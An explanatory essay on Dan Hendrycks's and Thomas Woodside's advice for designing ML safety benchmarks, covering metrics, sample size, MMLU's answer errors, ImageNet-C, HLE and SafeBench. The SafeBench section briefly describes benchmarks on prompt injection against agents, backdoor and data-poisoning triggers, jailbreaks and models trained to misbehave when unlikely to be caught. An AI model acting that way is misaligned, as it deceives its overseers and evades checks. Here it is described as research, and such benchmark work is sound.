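# Dan Hendrycks's Advice on Designing Benchmarks for Machine Learning Safety

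## Where the advice comes from and the reasoning behind it

In machine learning, a benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. The scoring rule, or metric, turns a system's answers into a number, usually accuracy (the share of correct answers). MMLU, one of the best-known benchmarks, consists of multiple-choice exam questions in dozens of subjects. For years, almost every language model developer published an MMLU score, and these scores were comparable because every model answered the same questions and was scored by the same rule.

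Dan Hendrycks helped create MMLU and is the executive director of the Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit. The Center for AI Safety (2024) gives its mission as reducing societal-scale risks from AI through research, field-building and advocacy. Hendrycks also helped create the GELU, a small mathematical component inside many neural networks, and two other widely used benchmarks. ImageNet-C tests whether image classifiers cope with corrupted pictures, and MATH is a set of competition mathematics problems. The success of his benchmarks is a reason to take his advice seriously, though some of it may reflect hindsight.

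### The texts and the prizes

The advice began as part of a larger case about AI safety. In 2022, Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside, the first employee of the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), wrote an overview of machine learning for readers who worried about AI but did not know how its researchers work. An early part of the overview dealt with metrics. Hendrycks and Woodside cover the subject more fully in *Devising ML Metrics*, a CAIS post.

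That post was most likely first published between June 2023 and March 2024. According to a note at its end, Woodside helped draft it in 2022. The Center for AI Safety's index of posts, *AI Risks*, lists it under October 29, 2024, but the index runs roughly from newest to oldest, and the post sits between items from June 2023 and March 2024. Two nearby posts have 2026 dates that are just as far out of order, so the displayed dates probably record later edits. The ideas are older and come from a time when computer vision was by far the largest part of the field, by the two writers' own count of citations, which is why many of their examples are about images.

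Also in 2022, CAIS announced *Prizes for ML Safety Benchmark Ideas*, offering $50,000 to $100,000 per winning idea. It promised at least $100,000 in total, rising to $500,000 if the entries were good enough. Entrants needed only a brief write-up explaining how the benchmark would work, without a dataset or code. The judges were Hendrycks and two alignment researchers, Paul Christiano and Collin Burns. CAIS referred anyone new to benchmark design to a document of generic tips. This may well have been an early version of the 2022 draft, though the announcement does not give the document's title.

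The prize money came from a regranting program of the Future Fund, the philanthropic arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which went bankrupt in November 2022. In one early reply, worried readers were told that the prize still stood. The website later went offline and CAIS cancelled the competition, apparently for lack of funds. A second competition, SafeBench, opened in March 2024 with a different sponsor and ran to completion.

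### Research goes where the numbers are

Hendrycks and Woodside start from the claim that theory offers little guidance in machine learning. Researchers try things, keep what raises the score, and often cannot explain why it worked. With a metric that everyone accepts, they can tell which of two methods is better without arguing about taste. They can also measure small gains, so one group can add half a percentage point to another's result. A problem without such a metric attracts few people, however important it is, because nobody can show progress on it. The Center for AI Safety post therefore concludes that anyone who wants the field to take up a neglected problem should first define a metric that tracks progress on it, and then turn the metric into a benchmark.

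Jason Wei, who has built language models at Google and OpenAI, holds much the same view. His *Successful language model evals* describes benchmarks as incentives for the research community and argues that a key job of a team's leader is to dictate which one the team optimizes. These accounts are plausible and come from people with direct experience. But neither Wei nor the CAIS writers compare problems that got a benchmark with similar problems that did not, so the size of a benchmark's effect remains a guess.

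The 2022 overview adds that datasets and research communities can outlast algorithms, which matters to people worried about systems that do not exist yet. Machine learning researchers periodically abandon their tools. Almost nothing from language processing before BERT, Google's 2018 language model, is still relevant, and neither are most vision techniques from before AlexNet, the neural network that won the ImageNet image-recognition contest in 2012. Hendrycks and Woodside call these upheavals tsunamis. They ask the reader to imagine someone in the late 2000s who wanted to make future AI safe. Hardly any algorithm that person devised would be in use today, but a dataset or a community of trained researchers might have lasted.

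ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs from 2009, fits this argument well. Language benchmarks fit it less well, because rapid progress can make a dataset obsolete along with the methods first tried on it. GLUE and SuperGLUE, two collections of language-understanding tasks, appeared in nearly every paper of the BERT era. Then models improved so fast that the tests could no longer show big gains and researchers stopped using them, as Wei recounts in a passage that a reader posted to the Effective Altruism Forum under the title *Successful language model evals by Jason Wei*.

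### Microcosms

A metric scores performance on a task, and that task is almost never the real problem. Hendrycks and Woodside call a good stand-in a "microcosm", a simpler problem that keeps the important features of a harder one. In their example, an engineer who wants to make a racing bicycle aerodynamic starts in a wind tunnel. Conditions there are much simpler than in a race, but air flows over the frame similarly enough that what the engineer learns also applies on the road.

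They explain ImageNet's long hold on vision research the same way. Few researchers cared about classifying cats for its own sake, but a network that did well on ImageNet also tended to do well at other tasks, such as locating objects in a scene or tracing their outlines. A stand-in fails when it leaves out what made the original problem hard. The two writers say this is true of some gridworlds, which are small checkerboard environments where researchers study toy agents.

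They say that finding a microcosm is the hard part. Collecting the data afterwards is mostly grunt work, and researchers who confuse the two end up with a large dataset that nobody wants. The Center for AI Safety post gives one concrete procedure for finding a microcosm. The designer spends time in the research community that the benchmark is for, collects the phrases its members use to explain a fuzzy concept, and puts them into a word cloud. The designer then judges each candidate task by how much of the cloud it would cover. If the concept were honesty, for example, the cloud might include "lying", "flattery" and "hiding what it knows", and a quiz on true and false statements would cover only a small part of it.

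Hendrycks and Woodside also advise designers not to build the first idea they think of. They say a designer should keep several half-formed ideas in mind, because a technical advance can suddenly make one of them feasible. They also say the designer should search the internet for data before spending millions of dollars on creating it. If nothing relevant turns up, they suggest, the idea may not be that good. This last tip suits mathematics problems and photographs better than safety, because some of the behavior that worries safety researchers would come from systems nobody has built, so there are no examples of it online to collect.

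### Why one flaw can sink a benchmark

Most benchmarks have little impact, and a few have a great deal. Hendrycks and Woodside attribute this to three features of benchmark design that in other settings produce power laws, distributions in which a few items account for most of the total.

The first is Hendrycks and Woodside's view that the qualities that determine a benchmark's impact multiply rather than add, so a serious weakness in one is hard to make up for with strength in the others. These qualities include ease of use, the cost of running the benchmark, its connection with a real problem, how hard it is to game (to raise the score without progress on the problem), and whether new methods have a realistic chance of improving on the best result so far. Suppose, for illustration, that six qualities each run from 0 to 1 and that impact is their product. A benchmark with 0.9 on all six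 has an impact of about 0.53. Lowering one of them to 0.1 reduces the impact to about 0.06, even though the average of the six is still 0.77.

The same arithmetic explains why the outcomes are lopsided. If impact is the product of many independent factors, its logarithm is the sum of their logarithms, and such a sum tends towards a bell curve. Impact itself then follows a log-normal distribution, with many small values and a few very large ones. This is not strictly a power law, though the upper end can look much like one.

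Preferential attachment makes the tail even longer. Researchers pick benchmarks that others already use, since a score is more useful when it can be compared with others, so each new user makes further use more likely. The remaining feature is that a designer works on what the post calls "the edge of chaos", trying to turn a vague idea into a single number. The designer has to make the idea precise enough to score without simplifying it so much that the score becomes meaningless.

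Hendrycks and Woodside offer no data for the multiplication claim, but Wei's cases give it some support. BIG-Bench, a very large collection of language tasks, was informative and is one of Wei's favorites. But it never gained much traction because one factor was bad: it was a pain to run, since different tasks needed different infrastructure. GPQA, a set of science questions, is a milder case. Its scores shift with the wording of the prompt, which Wei thinks makes it hard to use. Wei still considers it a good benchmark, so a moderate flaw evidently doesn't have to ruin one.

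Preferential attachment is also in some tension with the advice to copy successful benchmarks even where nobody can say why they have a given feature. Hendrycks and Woodside give this advice because these benchmarks have stood the test of time. ImageNet supports them, since its large number of categories made its scores harder to game, and this became clear only about a decade later. But if benchmarks attract users because they are already popular, some are popular because they were early, and a designer who copies everything about them will also copy their defects.

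### The four-part summary

A common summary of Hendrycks's advice lists clear metrics, slow saturation, ease of use and relevance. The Center for AI Safety post groups properties under only two headings, "clear evaluation" and "minimal barriers to entry", which correspond to clear metrics and ease of use.

Hendrycks and Woodside have no separate heading for saturation, the point at which top systems score so near the maximum that a benchmark no longer distinguishes between them. Their closest advice is to begin with a task on which current systems do badly. They list this under barriers to entry, and their reason is more to attract researchers than to keep the benchmark useful for longer, since researchers who see a score of 90% assume that little is left to do. They also ask for benchmarks that never need updating, but their reason is to keep scores comparable over time. Wei explicitly warns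 that a benchmark must not saturate too quickly.

The post has no heading for relevance either, but relevance is part of its whole argument, from the opening requirement that metrics correlate with progress on problems people care about to the idea of a microcosm. The Center for AI Safety's blurb on its index page gives relevance equal rank among three requirements: clear evaluation, minimal barriers to entry and an important phenomenon made concrete. Its online course, Introduction to ML Safety, lists no lecture on benchmark design, so the post remains the main statement of the advice.

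### SafeBench

CAIS applied its own criteria in the SafeBench competition. Its announcement, *$250K in Prizes*, offered three prizes of $50,000 and five of $20,000, funded by the philanthropy Schmidt Sciences, for benchmarks submitted between March 25, 2024 and February 25, 2025. The four categories were the same as in 2022: robustness against adversaries and unusual situations, monitoring for misuse and unexpected behavior, alignment with human values that are hard to specify, and safety applications. Entrants now had to submit a paper or a thorough write-up with source code, rather than just an idea, and their benchmarks had to separate safety clearly from general capabilities. Hendrycks judged the entries with Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon, Bo Li of the University of Chicago and Mark Greaves of AI2050, a Schmidt Sciences program.

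The competition received nearly one hundred submissions. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) published the results in a newsletter issue, *An Open Letter Attempts to Block OpenAI Restructuring*, which gives three judging criteria: how clearly a benchmark assesses safety, how beneficial progress on it would be, and how easily others can evaluate the measurements. An outside directory of competitions, *Challenges or prizes related to top problems*, lists those three and adds fine-grained measurement, appropriate difficulty and working code. CAIS's announcement confirms the code requirement, but the directory is the only source for the other two.

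The first prizes went to three benchmarks about security:

- Cybench sets language models forty professional-level hacking exercises of the capture-the-flag kind, in which the solver must find a hidden piece of text.
- AgentDojo tests AI agents that work with untrusted data, where an attacker may have planted instructions. It has 97 tasks and more than six hundred security test cases.
- BackdoorLLM compares ways of planting hidden triggers in a model, for example by poisoning its training data.

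The five second-prize winners were more varied. CVE-Bench asks agents to exploit forty critical flaws in real web applications. JailBreakV uses 20,000 text prompts and 8,000 images to test whether tricks that break a text model's safeguards also work on models that accept images. The Situational Awareness Dataset has over 13,000 questions about what a model knows about itself and its circumstances, and BioLP-bench measures whether models can find and correct errors in laboratory protocols. Poser consists of 324 pairs of models, in which one model is consistently well behaved and the other is trained to misbehave when it is unlikely to be caught. The task is to tell them apart using only their internal workings. Poser's creators could not have found these pairs online and had to make them.

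Not all the winners follow the written advice. The judges praised the first-prize benchmarks for their large datasets, but Cybench has forty tasks, far fewer than the few thousand test examples that Hendrycks and Woodside recommend. On several of the eight winners, including Cybench and CVE-Bench, a higher score means a more capable model, not a safer one, which is hard to reconcile with the rule about separating safety from capability.

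### Who has taken up the advice

The US and UK government AI safety institutes and Anthropic have all run Cybench on frontier models. The written advice has attracted less notice. The forum reader who posted Wei's list added a pointer to the CAIS post *Devising ML Metrics*, and the two overlap considerably, including in their insistence on a single number. Because the pointer was not Wei's, the list is not evidence that the post had any influence.

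The most direct response comes from Pattern Labs, a company that tests AI systems for security risks. In *What Makes an Evaluation Useful*, Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025) cite Hendrycks and Woodside among several general guides to benchmarking and object that such guides miss problems specific to safety. Their procedure starts from a decision to be made, such as whether to release a model. Before writing any tests, the designer works out who might do harm and how, which abilities that person lacks, and how skilled an AI system would have to be to supply them.

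The details of a test can change what it measures. In one example from Gekker and colleagues, a model has to find a weakness in a piece of software, but it may instead remember the weakness from its training data or look it up online. Cutting off internet access prevents the lookup but makes the test less realistic, since real attackers are online. They also doubt that many results can easily be combined into one score, because whether success on 5% of the tasks is alarming depends on the threat. The disagreement comes partly from a difference in purpose. Hendrycks and Woodside want a number that will draw hundreds of researchers to a problem, while a company deciding whether to release a model needs to know which harms the model would make easier.

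## Clear scoring and the ability to detect small gains

Hendrycks and Woodside call clear evaluation perhaps the most important quality of a benchmark. Most of the scoring rules in the Center for AI Safety post are meant to help people tell what a new score means and whether it really beats the previous best.

The two writers therefore recommend the metric that a field already uses, which is usually accuracy. They think a benchmark needs a very good reason to use a different one, such as cross-entropy loss. This loss depends on how much probability a model gave to each correct answer, and lower is better. They ask what a loss of 1.8 means. It means roughly that the model gave the correct answer a 17% chance, but few people could work that out without a calculator.

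Accuracy is a familiar metric, but it gives a confident correct answer and a lucky guess the same score. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives an example in which scoring the probability a model assigns to the correct answer, instead of marking a single response right or wrong, reduces the variance of the model's average score by two-thirds. This only works when the model answers without writing out its reasoning first.

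Accuracy also has a clear floor and ceiling. On four-option questions, random guessing earns 25% and the maximum is 100%. Hendrycks and Woodside expect researchers to avoid a benchmark whose metric has no clear ceiling, for fear that no improvement is left. They want random and human scores listed beside the models' scores so that newcomers can follow the results. They also like tasks on which a model could beat experts, such as recognizing rare species, since no person knows many thousands of them.

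MMLU follows most of this advice. It has 14,079 test questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law, with at least 100 questions in each. The main score is accuracy over all the questions. In *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) tested four sizes of OpenAI's language model GPT-3. The three smaller ones scored between 24.9% and 26.0%, and the largest scored 43.9%. Random guessing would score about 25%, so the smaller models were doing no better than chance.

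The human scores are less reliable. Untrained crowd workers got 34.5%. The expert score of 89.8% is an estimate, based on the results of exam-takers at the 95th percentile where these exist and on educated guesses where they don't. No group of experts has taken the test, so a model that scores 90% has only beaten this estimate.

*BetterBench* (Reuel, Hardy and colleagues, 2024) later rated 24 benchmarks on 46 criteria drawn from the literature and interviews. It cited the CAIS post in support of the criteria on floors, ceilings and reference scores. It also mentioned the post's rule about detecting a 1% gain, but left it out of the ratings, along with other considerations that depend on context or are hard for outsiders to verify.

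### How many questions a one-point gain takes

The rule is that a dataset should be large enough to detect a 1% improvement reliably, which Hendrycks and Woodside say usually means at least a few thousand test examples. They give no calculation for this figure, but a standard one exists.

It treats a benchmark's questions as a random sample from all the questions the designer might have asked. A different sample would have produced slightly different scores, so a small gap between two models may be luck. By convention, researchers accept a 5% risk of seeing a difference between two equally good models, and want an 80% chance (the "power" of the test) of detecting a real one. The number of questions they need is then

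n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × V / g²

Here g is the true gap in accuracy and V is the variance of the difference between the two models' scores on a single question. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and the 80%.

Suppose each model answers a separate set of questions and gets about half right. A right-or-wrong score with accuracy p has a variance of p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at 50%. The variances of independent samples add, so V is 0.5. For a gap of one percentage point, g is 0.01 and n is about 39,000 questions per model.

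Usually, however, both models answer the same questions. The difference between their scores then depends only on the questions they disagree on, meaning those that one model gets right and the other gets wrong. If these make up a share d of the test, V equals d − g². Suppose d is 5%, with the better model alone correct on 3% of the questions and the other alone correct on 2%. Then n is about 3,900, and the rule works. Each extra percentage point of disagreement adds roughly 785 questions to n, so a test of 3,000 questions is large enough only if the models disagree on less than 4% of them.

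Most pairs of models disagree more than that. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs and found that, on most benchmarks, V is close to p(1 − p) even when both models answer the same questions. The formula then gives these requirements for a one-point gap:

| Comparison | V | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|
| Separate questions, accuracy near 50% | 0.50 | 39,000 per model |
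| Same questions, typical pair near 50% | 0.25 | 19,600 |
| Same questions, typical pair near 90% | 0.09 | 7,100 |
| Same questions, disagreement on 5% | 0.05 | 3,900 |

A few thousand questions are enough to detect a small gain when two models give nearly the same answers, as two versions of one system might, or when both score close to 0% or 100%. Hendrycks advises beginning with a task on which current systems do badly, but as systems improve, their scores pass through the middle of the range, where small gains are hardest to detect. This is less of a problem if early gains are large, as they often are.

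The rule suited the language benchmarks of its time better. In *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020) estimated the smallest gain over the best system that each test set in the GLUE collection could detect with 80% power. The estimates included 1.02 points for a test set with 1,821 examples, 1.23 for one with 3,000 and 0.55 for one with 5,463. The best systems already scored above 90% on all three.

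*Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) applied the formula to the top ten models on a public leaderboard for MMLU-Pro, a test with 12,032 questions. When two models ranked next to each other had very similar patterns of right and wrong answers, 2,300 to 4,600 questions would have been enough to confirm a gap of about one point. But four of the nine gaps between adjacent models were too small for even the full test to detect reliably. Three of those four were under a quarter of a point, so the problem is more that people take such close rankings seriously than that the benchmark is flawed.

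The number of questions needed is inversely proportional to the square of the gap to be detected. Miller suggests at least 1,000 questions for a new benchmark because, in a worked example, that number detects a gap of three points. Detecting a gap of one point would take nine times as many. The same relationship holds for showing that two models are equally good. According to *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026), which compares models with their compressed versions, narrowing the permitted difference from two points to one quadruples the number of questions needed.

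The number of questions can also overstate a benchmark's precision. On DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, Miller found that accounting for this grouping tripled the margin of error, equivalent to having one-ninth as many questions. Language models often answer the same question differently on different tries, and Wang found that this usually adds more noise than the choice of questions does. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, a typical pair of models must differ by 11 points for the gap to be statistically significant at the 5% level if the analysis ignores that both answered the same questions. Comparing the models question by question and averaging over many tries reduces this to between two and four points. A designer with few questions can therefore gain precision by running each one many times, though this makes the benchmark more expensive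 to use.

The forty hacking tasks in Cybench can reveal a large jump in ability, but they are poor at detecting small improvements. Each task is worth 2.5 points, so a one-point gain is impossible on a single run. If two models get different results on eight tasks, the better one has to win all eight to pass the usual 5% test, since equally good models would split them seven to one or more unevenly about 7% of the time. Some researchers accept small tests because nobody solves hard tasks by guessing, and Wang grants that a single solution to an important open problem would be informative. But once models solve some of the tasks and fail others, their scores are again subject to ordinary noise.

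Rare failures cause a different problem for safety tests, because they make improvements hard to detect. According to *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026), HarmBench, with 400 prompts, would detect a drop from 1% harmful responses in one model to 0.5% in its successor only 18.7% of the time, and 80% power would take about 4,670 prompts per model. A small test can still put an upper bound on a single model's failure rate. If a model gives no harmful response to 400 prompts, its true rate is probably below 0.75%.

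Benchmark developers rarely give readers the information needed to make such judgments. Of the 24 benchmarks that Reuel and colleagues rated, 14 included neither repeated runs of the same model nor any estimate of uncertainty.

### ImageNet-C and the choice of a baseline

ImageNet-C shows how much the choice of metric can matter. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, applied 15 kinds of corruption, such as blur, snow and fog, to ImageNet photographs at five levels of severity. Each image classifier therefore has 75 error rates. Some corruptions are harder than others, so Hendrycks and Dietterich divide by the errors of AlexNet, the 2012 network. For each kind of corruption, the corruption error (CE) is

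CE = 100 × (E₁ + E₂ + E₃ + E₄ + E₅) / (A₁ + A₂ + A₃ + A₄ + A₅)

where E₁ to E₅ are the classifier's error rates at the five levels and A₁ to A₅ are AlexNet's. The average over the 15 kinds is the mean corruption error, or mCE. A perfect classifier scores 0 and AlexNet scores 100. The metric is unusual, but it is built from ordinary error rates and gives a single number with an obvious best value and a familiar baseline.

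However, a classifier can lower its mCE just by becoming more accurate on all images, clean ones included. The relative version therefore subtracts the error on clean images, written E₀ and A₀:

Relative CE = 100 × (E₁ + … + E₅ − 5E₀) / (A₁ + … + A₅ − 5A₀)

ResNet-50, a later and more accurate network, has a clean error of 23.9%, against AlexNet's 43.5%. If AlexNet's error averaged 80% on one kind of corruption and ResNet-50's averaged 61%, ResNet-50's CE would be 76, a clear improvement. But its error would have risen 37.1 points from its clean level, compared with 36.5 for AlexNet, so its relative CE would be 102, slightly worse than AlexNet's. The actual averages over all 15 kinds of corruption are similar, at 76.7 for the mCE and 105.0 for the relative version. Hendrycks and Dietterich conclude that robustness in itself had barely changed between the two networks.

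The relative score isn't enough by itself either. A classifier that guesses at random is equally bad on clean and corrupted images, so its relative score is about 0, which looks perfect. Readers also need the clean error or the ordinary mCE, and it is hard to summarize ImageNet-C results in one number without losing something important.

### Wrong answers and MMLU's real ceiling

MMLU's nominal ceiling is 100%, but its answer key contains mistakes. For *Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema, Leang and colleagues, 2024), 14 experts rechecked 5,700 questions, 100 from each subject, and found faults in more than 9% of them. The estimate for the whole test is 6.49%. Some questions refer to an equation or a survey that is missing. Others have several correct options or none, and sometimes the key marks the wrong one. Virology was the worst subject, with faults in 57% of the sample, including a question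 whose official answer is to send the American army to West Africa to prevent outbreaks of Ebola.

If e is the share of faulty questions and m is the share of those on which a perfectly informed model would still match the key, the real ceiling is

ceiling = (1 − e) + e × m

If 6.49% of the questions have errors (e) and a model matches the key on 25% of them (m), as it would by guessing, the ceiling is about 95%. The ceiling would be somewhat higher if the intended answer to an unclear question is often easy to guess, and it cannot be lower than 93.5%. A 95% ceiling is only about five points above the expert estimate, and a model that scores well above 95% may have memorized the key.

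Gema and colleagues also report that model rankings change substantially when they drop the faulty questions. In virology, one version of Llama 3.1 rises from 16th to joint first. Removing bad questions cannot explain all of these changes. GPT-4's score on human sexuality falls from 91% to 43%, and removal alone could cause that drop only if it eliminated more than four-fifths of the questions. The scores from before the removal came from HELM, a separate leaderboard, so differences in testing procedure probably contributed.

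Correcting the answer key conflicts with the advice against frequent updates. Reuel and colleagues suggest labeling even minor changes as new versions. If developers also save each model's answers, they can rescore old models without running them again. This works when the key was wrong or a question was deleted, but not when a question was rewritten.

*BetterBench* rated 24 benchmarks and gave MMLU the lowest rating, 5.5 out of 15, although MMLU was among the most widely used. The checklist gives equal weight to criteria such as code documentation and a contact person, so the low rating doesn't prove that MMLU's scores are meaningless. But MMLU does show that a benchmark can succeed without being well made.

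### One number or many

Hendrycks and Woodside know that some researchers are reluctant to average across different categories, and call this reluctance "a very bad idea". The objection to averaging is that it hides what a reader may most need to know. GPT-3 averaged 43.9% on MMLU, with subject scores ranging from 69% in US foreign policy to 26% in college chemistry, which is about the level of guessing. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves described MMLU's range of subjects as ideal for finding a model's blind spots, and worried about poor results in law and morality.

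The post defends using a single score on practical grounds. Researchers would rather report one number than eight, nobody can remember a dozen subtly different ones, and a benchmark with a single score is much more likely to be used. A statistical argument, which the post does not make, also favors a single score. With 100 questions in a subject and accuracy near 50%, two typical models have to differ by about 14 points before the test can reliably detect the difference. And if someone compares two equally good models in all 57 subjects, about three will show a statistically significant difference by chance.

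But an average can also look more certain than it is. In Kotawala's data, the fourth and fifth models on MMLU-Pro are 6.6 points apart. If the questions are treated as independent, 432 of them are enough to confirm the gap. The lead comes largely from particular subjects, though, and accounting for this raises the number of questions needed to 13,621, more than the test contains. With a different choice of subjects, the gap might have been much smaller.

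The single-number rule therefore works for a headline but not for a full report. Wang asks the people who run leaderboards to release every model's result on every question. Anyone can then check a particular subject or calculate a margin of error, while the headline stays simple enough to attract researchers. These detailed results matter more for safety benchmarks, where a model can have a good average score and still be dangerous in one category.

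## Ease of use, room for improvement and resistance to gaming

A benchmark with a clear score and plenty of questions can still go unused because it is too much trouble to run. Hendrycks and Woodside's second group of rules therefore aims to lower barriers to entry.

### Making a benchmark easy to run

Hendrycks advises designers to be wary of mixing many types of data. Few researchers have the skills to work on a benchmark that combines images, text and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). The code should be clean and well documented, because researchers who can't work out how to run a benchmark may give up. The Center for AI Safety post also warns that some industry labs ban widely used software packages, for security reasons among others, so those labs can't use a benchmark that depends on a banned package.

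Hendrycks applied similar thinking to Machiavelli, a benchmark that has AI agents play text adventure games and tracks whether they lie or mistreat other characters. He discussed it in September 2024 on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, in the episode *GELU, MMLU, & X-Risk Defense in Depth, with the Great Dan Hendrycks*. Text games were enough to test agents' decisions. A video game such as Grand Theft Auto could also have tested them, but it would have required more computing power and the right graphics drivers.

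Adding a second data type can make a benchmark's scores harder to compare. In Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of 2,500 very hard academic questions from CAIS and the data company Scale AI, about 14% of the questions come with an image. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, leaves these out so that it can compare all models on the same 2,158 questions. Its HLE scores are therefore not directly comparable with scores on the full set.

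Hendrycks and Woodside also want the paper that introduces a benchmark to report a trivial baseline and a modified method that beats it. This shows other researchers that progress is possible. It also forces the designers to use their own benchmark and discover what is annoying about it. MATH, Hendrycks's set of 12,500 competition mathematics problems, follows this rule. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues released a large collection of practice exercises along with the test in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (2021). A small model trained on these exercises did about as well as a model 130 times its size that had not trained on them. The HLE paper only tests existing models. That may matter less today, when most gains on such tests come from companies training better general models rather than from researchers' new methods.

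### Human grading and the Remote Labor Index

Another rule is that people should not have to grade the answers. Human grading is expensive, and academics need approval from an ethics board to collect it. Hendrycks and Woodside also argue that if only a person can tell whether an answer is good, the designer has no well-formed idea of good performance and has not yet found a microcosm. People may help build the benchmark, but it should run without them afterwards.

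Hendrycks later helped make a benchmark that breaks this rule completely. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti et al., 2025) collects 240 freelance projects, including animations, floor plans, audio editing and web games. Most came from people who had done the work for pay. Each project has a written brief, the input files and the professional's finished work. The median project took a person 11.5 hours and cost $200, and the whole set represents more than 6,000 hours of work.

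An AI agent gets the brief and the files and produces its own version. Three evaluators compare this with the professional's work and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it. The main metric, the automation rate, is the share of projects on which the agent's work passes. Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed checklists, but an agent's work could meet every item and still fall short of professional standards, especially in design. They also judged that automated graders were not yet capable of the evaluation, which involves opening dozens of file types and examining videos and 3D models.

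In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%, about six projects. Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each managed 2.1%, about five. Agents have improved a great deal since then, so these figures are only a starting point. It is also hard to rank agents when their scores are this close to zero, since one project separates first place from second. Mazeika and colleagues therefore added a second metric. Evaluators compare two agents' attempts at the same project and say which is closer to acceptable, and these comparisons are used to calculate an Elo rating, as in chess. With the human professionals fixed at 1,000, Manus was rated 509 and the weakest agent, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was rated 411.

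The practical objection to human grading is strong here. An evaluation takes 11.4 minutes on average, so three evaluators need more than 130 hours in total to grade one agent. CAIS and Scale AI also keep 230 of the projects private to prevent training on them. An outside group can try the grading software on the ten public projects, but it can't easily test one small change after another, which is how Hendrycks and Woodside expect a benchmark to drive research.

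Their other objection, that human grading reveals a confused idea of performance, is less convincing. "Would a client accept this?" is a clear standard, and in the real freelance market a person applies it. It is harder to tell whether evaluators apply it consistently. Mazeika and colleagues report 94.4% agreement between evaluators, but nearly every project fails, and two evaluators who each passed 2.5% of projects at random would agree about 95% of the time. High agreement will be better evidence of consistency once agents pass a larger share, though Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as the agents' work becomes more complex.

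Language models now allow a compromise in grading that was hardly available in 2022, when Woodside helped draft the advice. Humanity's Last Exam has many short-answer questions, and a model checks whether each response matches the answer key. This is cheap and needs no human graders, but it only works for questions with an answer key.

### Starting low

The post advises designers to find what current systems still get wrong and remove the parts they have solved, so that the benchmark starts with the low scores that attract researchers. Suppose a model gets 900 of 1,000 questions right. If the designer deletes 800 of those 900, the score falls from 90% to 50%, although the model is the same. Hendrycks used a version of this filter on the photographs in the benchmark ImageNet-A.

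A designer can also look for a harder subject, which is how MMLU and MATH began. Hendrycks told The Cognitive Revolution that new tests of language understanding lasted only a few months before models mastered them. Hendrycks was building a test of ethical understanding at the time and, needing harder cases, turned to questions about tort and criminal law. The team then expanded to nearly any exam that people take and spent about a month copying and pasting questions. MMLU's results showed that models were especially weak in science and mathematics, so the next benchmark was MATH.

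These are early and late scores for the three benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Early score | Late score | Points gained per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 43.9% (GPT-3, September 2020) | Over 90% (several models, January 2025) | About 0.9 |
| MATH | 6.9% (best model in the paper, March 2021) | 97.3% (DeepSeek-R1, January 2025) | About 2.0 |
| HLE | 8.0% (OpenAI's o1, early 2025) | 74.2% (Claude Fable 5.2 with tools, November 2026) | About 3.0 |

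*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) gives the late MMLU score and the early HLE score. DeepSeek reported its MATH score on a widely used sample of 500 problems, and Anthropic reported Fable 5.2's HLE score when it released the model. The two HLE scores are not fully comparable, because o1 had no tools such as web search or code execution.

HLE started with low scores but did not last long, losing 66 of its 92 points of room in 22 months. MMLU started with the least room and lasted at least as long as MATH, which started near zero. Three benchmarks from different years are not enough to separate the effect of the starting score from the general speed-up in AI, but they do show that a low score is a poor guide to how long it will stay low. That depends on whether developers are about to supply the missing ability. Hendrycks said MMLU scores paused for a long time in the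 high 80s because nobody had yet trained a model much larger than GPT-4. The interview also contains a correct forecast that models would beat MMLU and MATH within a year or two. Hendrycks expected first scores of 0% to 10% on HLE but would not guess whether models would "blow past it" or need several years.

Scores on a benchmark can also start low because it was released too early. The Machiavelli benchmark was little used in 2024, and Hendrycks thought this was because models were still poor agents. He now does less work that will only become relevant in two years.

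The advice about leaving room for improvement does not fit benchmarks on which nobody should be trying to raise the score. Hendrycks described a planned virology test in which a model is given a picture of a laboratory bench and a goal, and must say what to do next. A high score could mean that the model would help someone make a biological weapon, so Hendrycks wants scores to stay low.

### How HLE collected wrong answers

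HLE's first scores were low because it filtered out questions that leading models could already answer. Experts around the world submitted questions, with prizes of hundreds or thousands of dollars for good ones. Several leading models tried each question before any reviewer saw it. A short-answer question passed only if every model failed, but a multiple-choice question could pass if one model answered correctly, since that model might have guessed. According to Phan and colleagues, about 70,000 attempts yielded about 13,000 questions that passed, and human reviewers then chose among them.

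The filter lowered the first scores for reasons that had little to do with ability. o1, which scored best on the full set, was one of the models used in the filter, so it had already failed almost every question once. Its 8% came partly from answering differently on another try. An equally able model that wasn't used in the filter would probably have scored higher.

The filter also favors questions with wrong answer keys. A model that answers such a question correctly fails to match the key, so the filter counts the question as hard. If w is the share of submitted questions with a wrong key, and s is the share of the sound questions that at least one model solves, then the share of wrong keys among the questions that survive is roughly

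w / (w + (1 − w)(1 − s))

Suppose 5% of submissions have a wrong answer key and the models solve 80% of the rest. If a filter removes the questions the models solve, about 50 bad questions and 190 good ones remain from 1,000 submissions, an error rate of 21%. If the models solve 90% of the good questions, the error rate rises to 34%. The same filter therefore produces a higher error rate as models improve, unless reviewers catch the errors.

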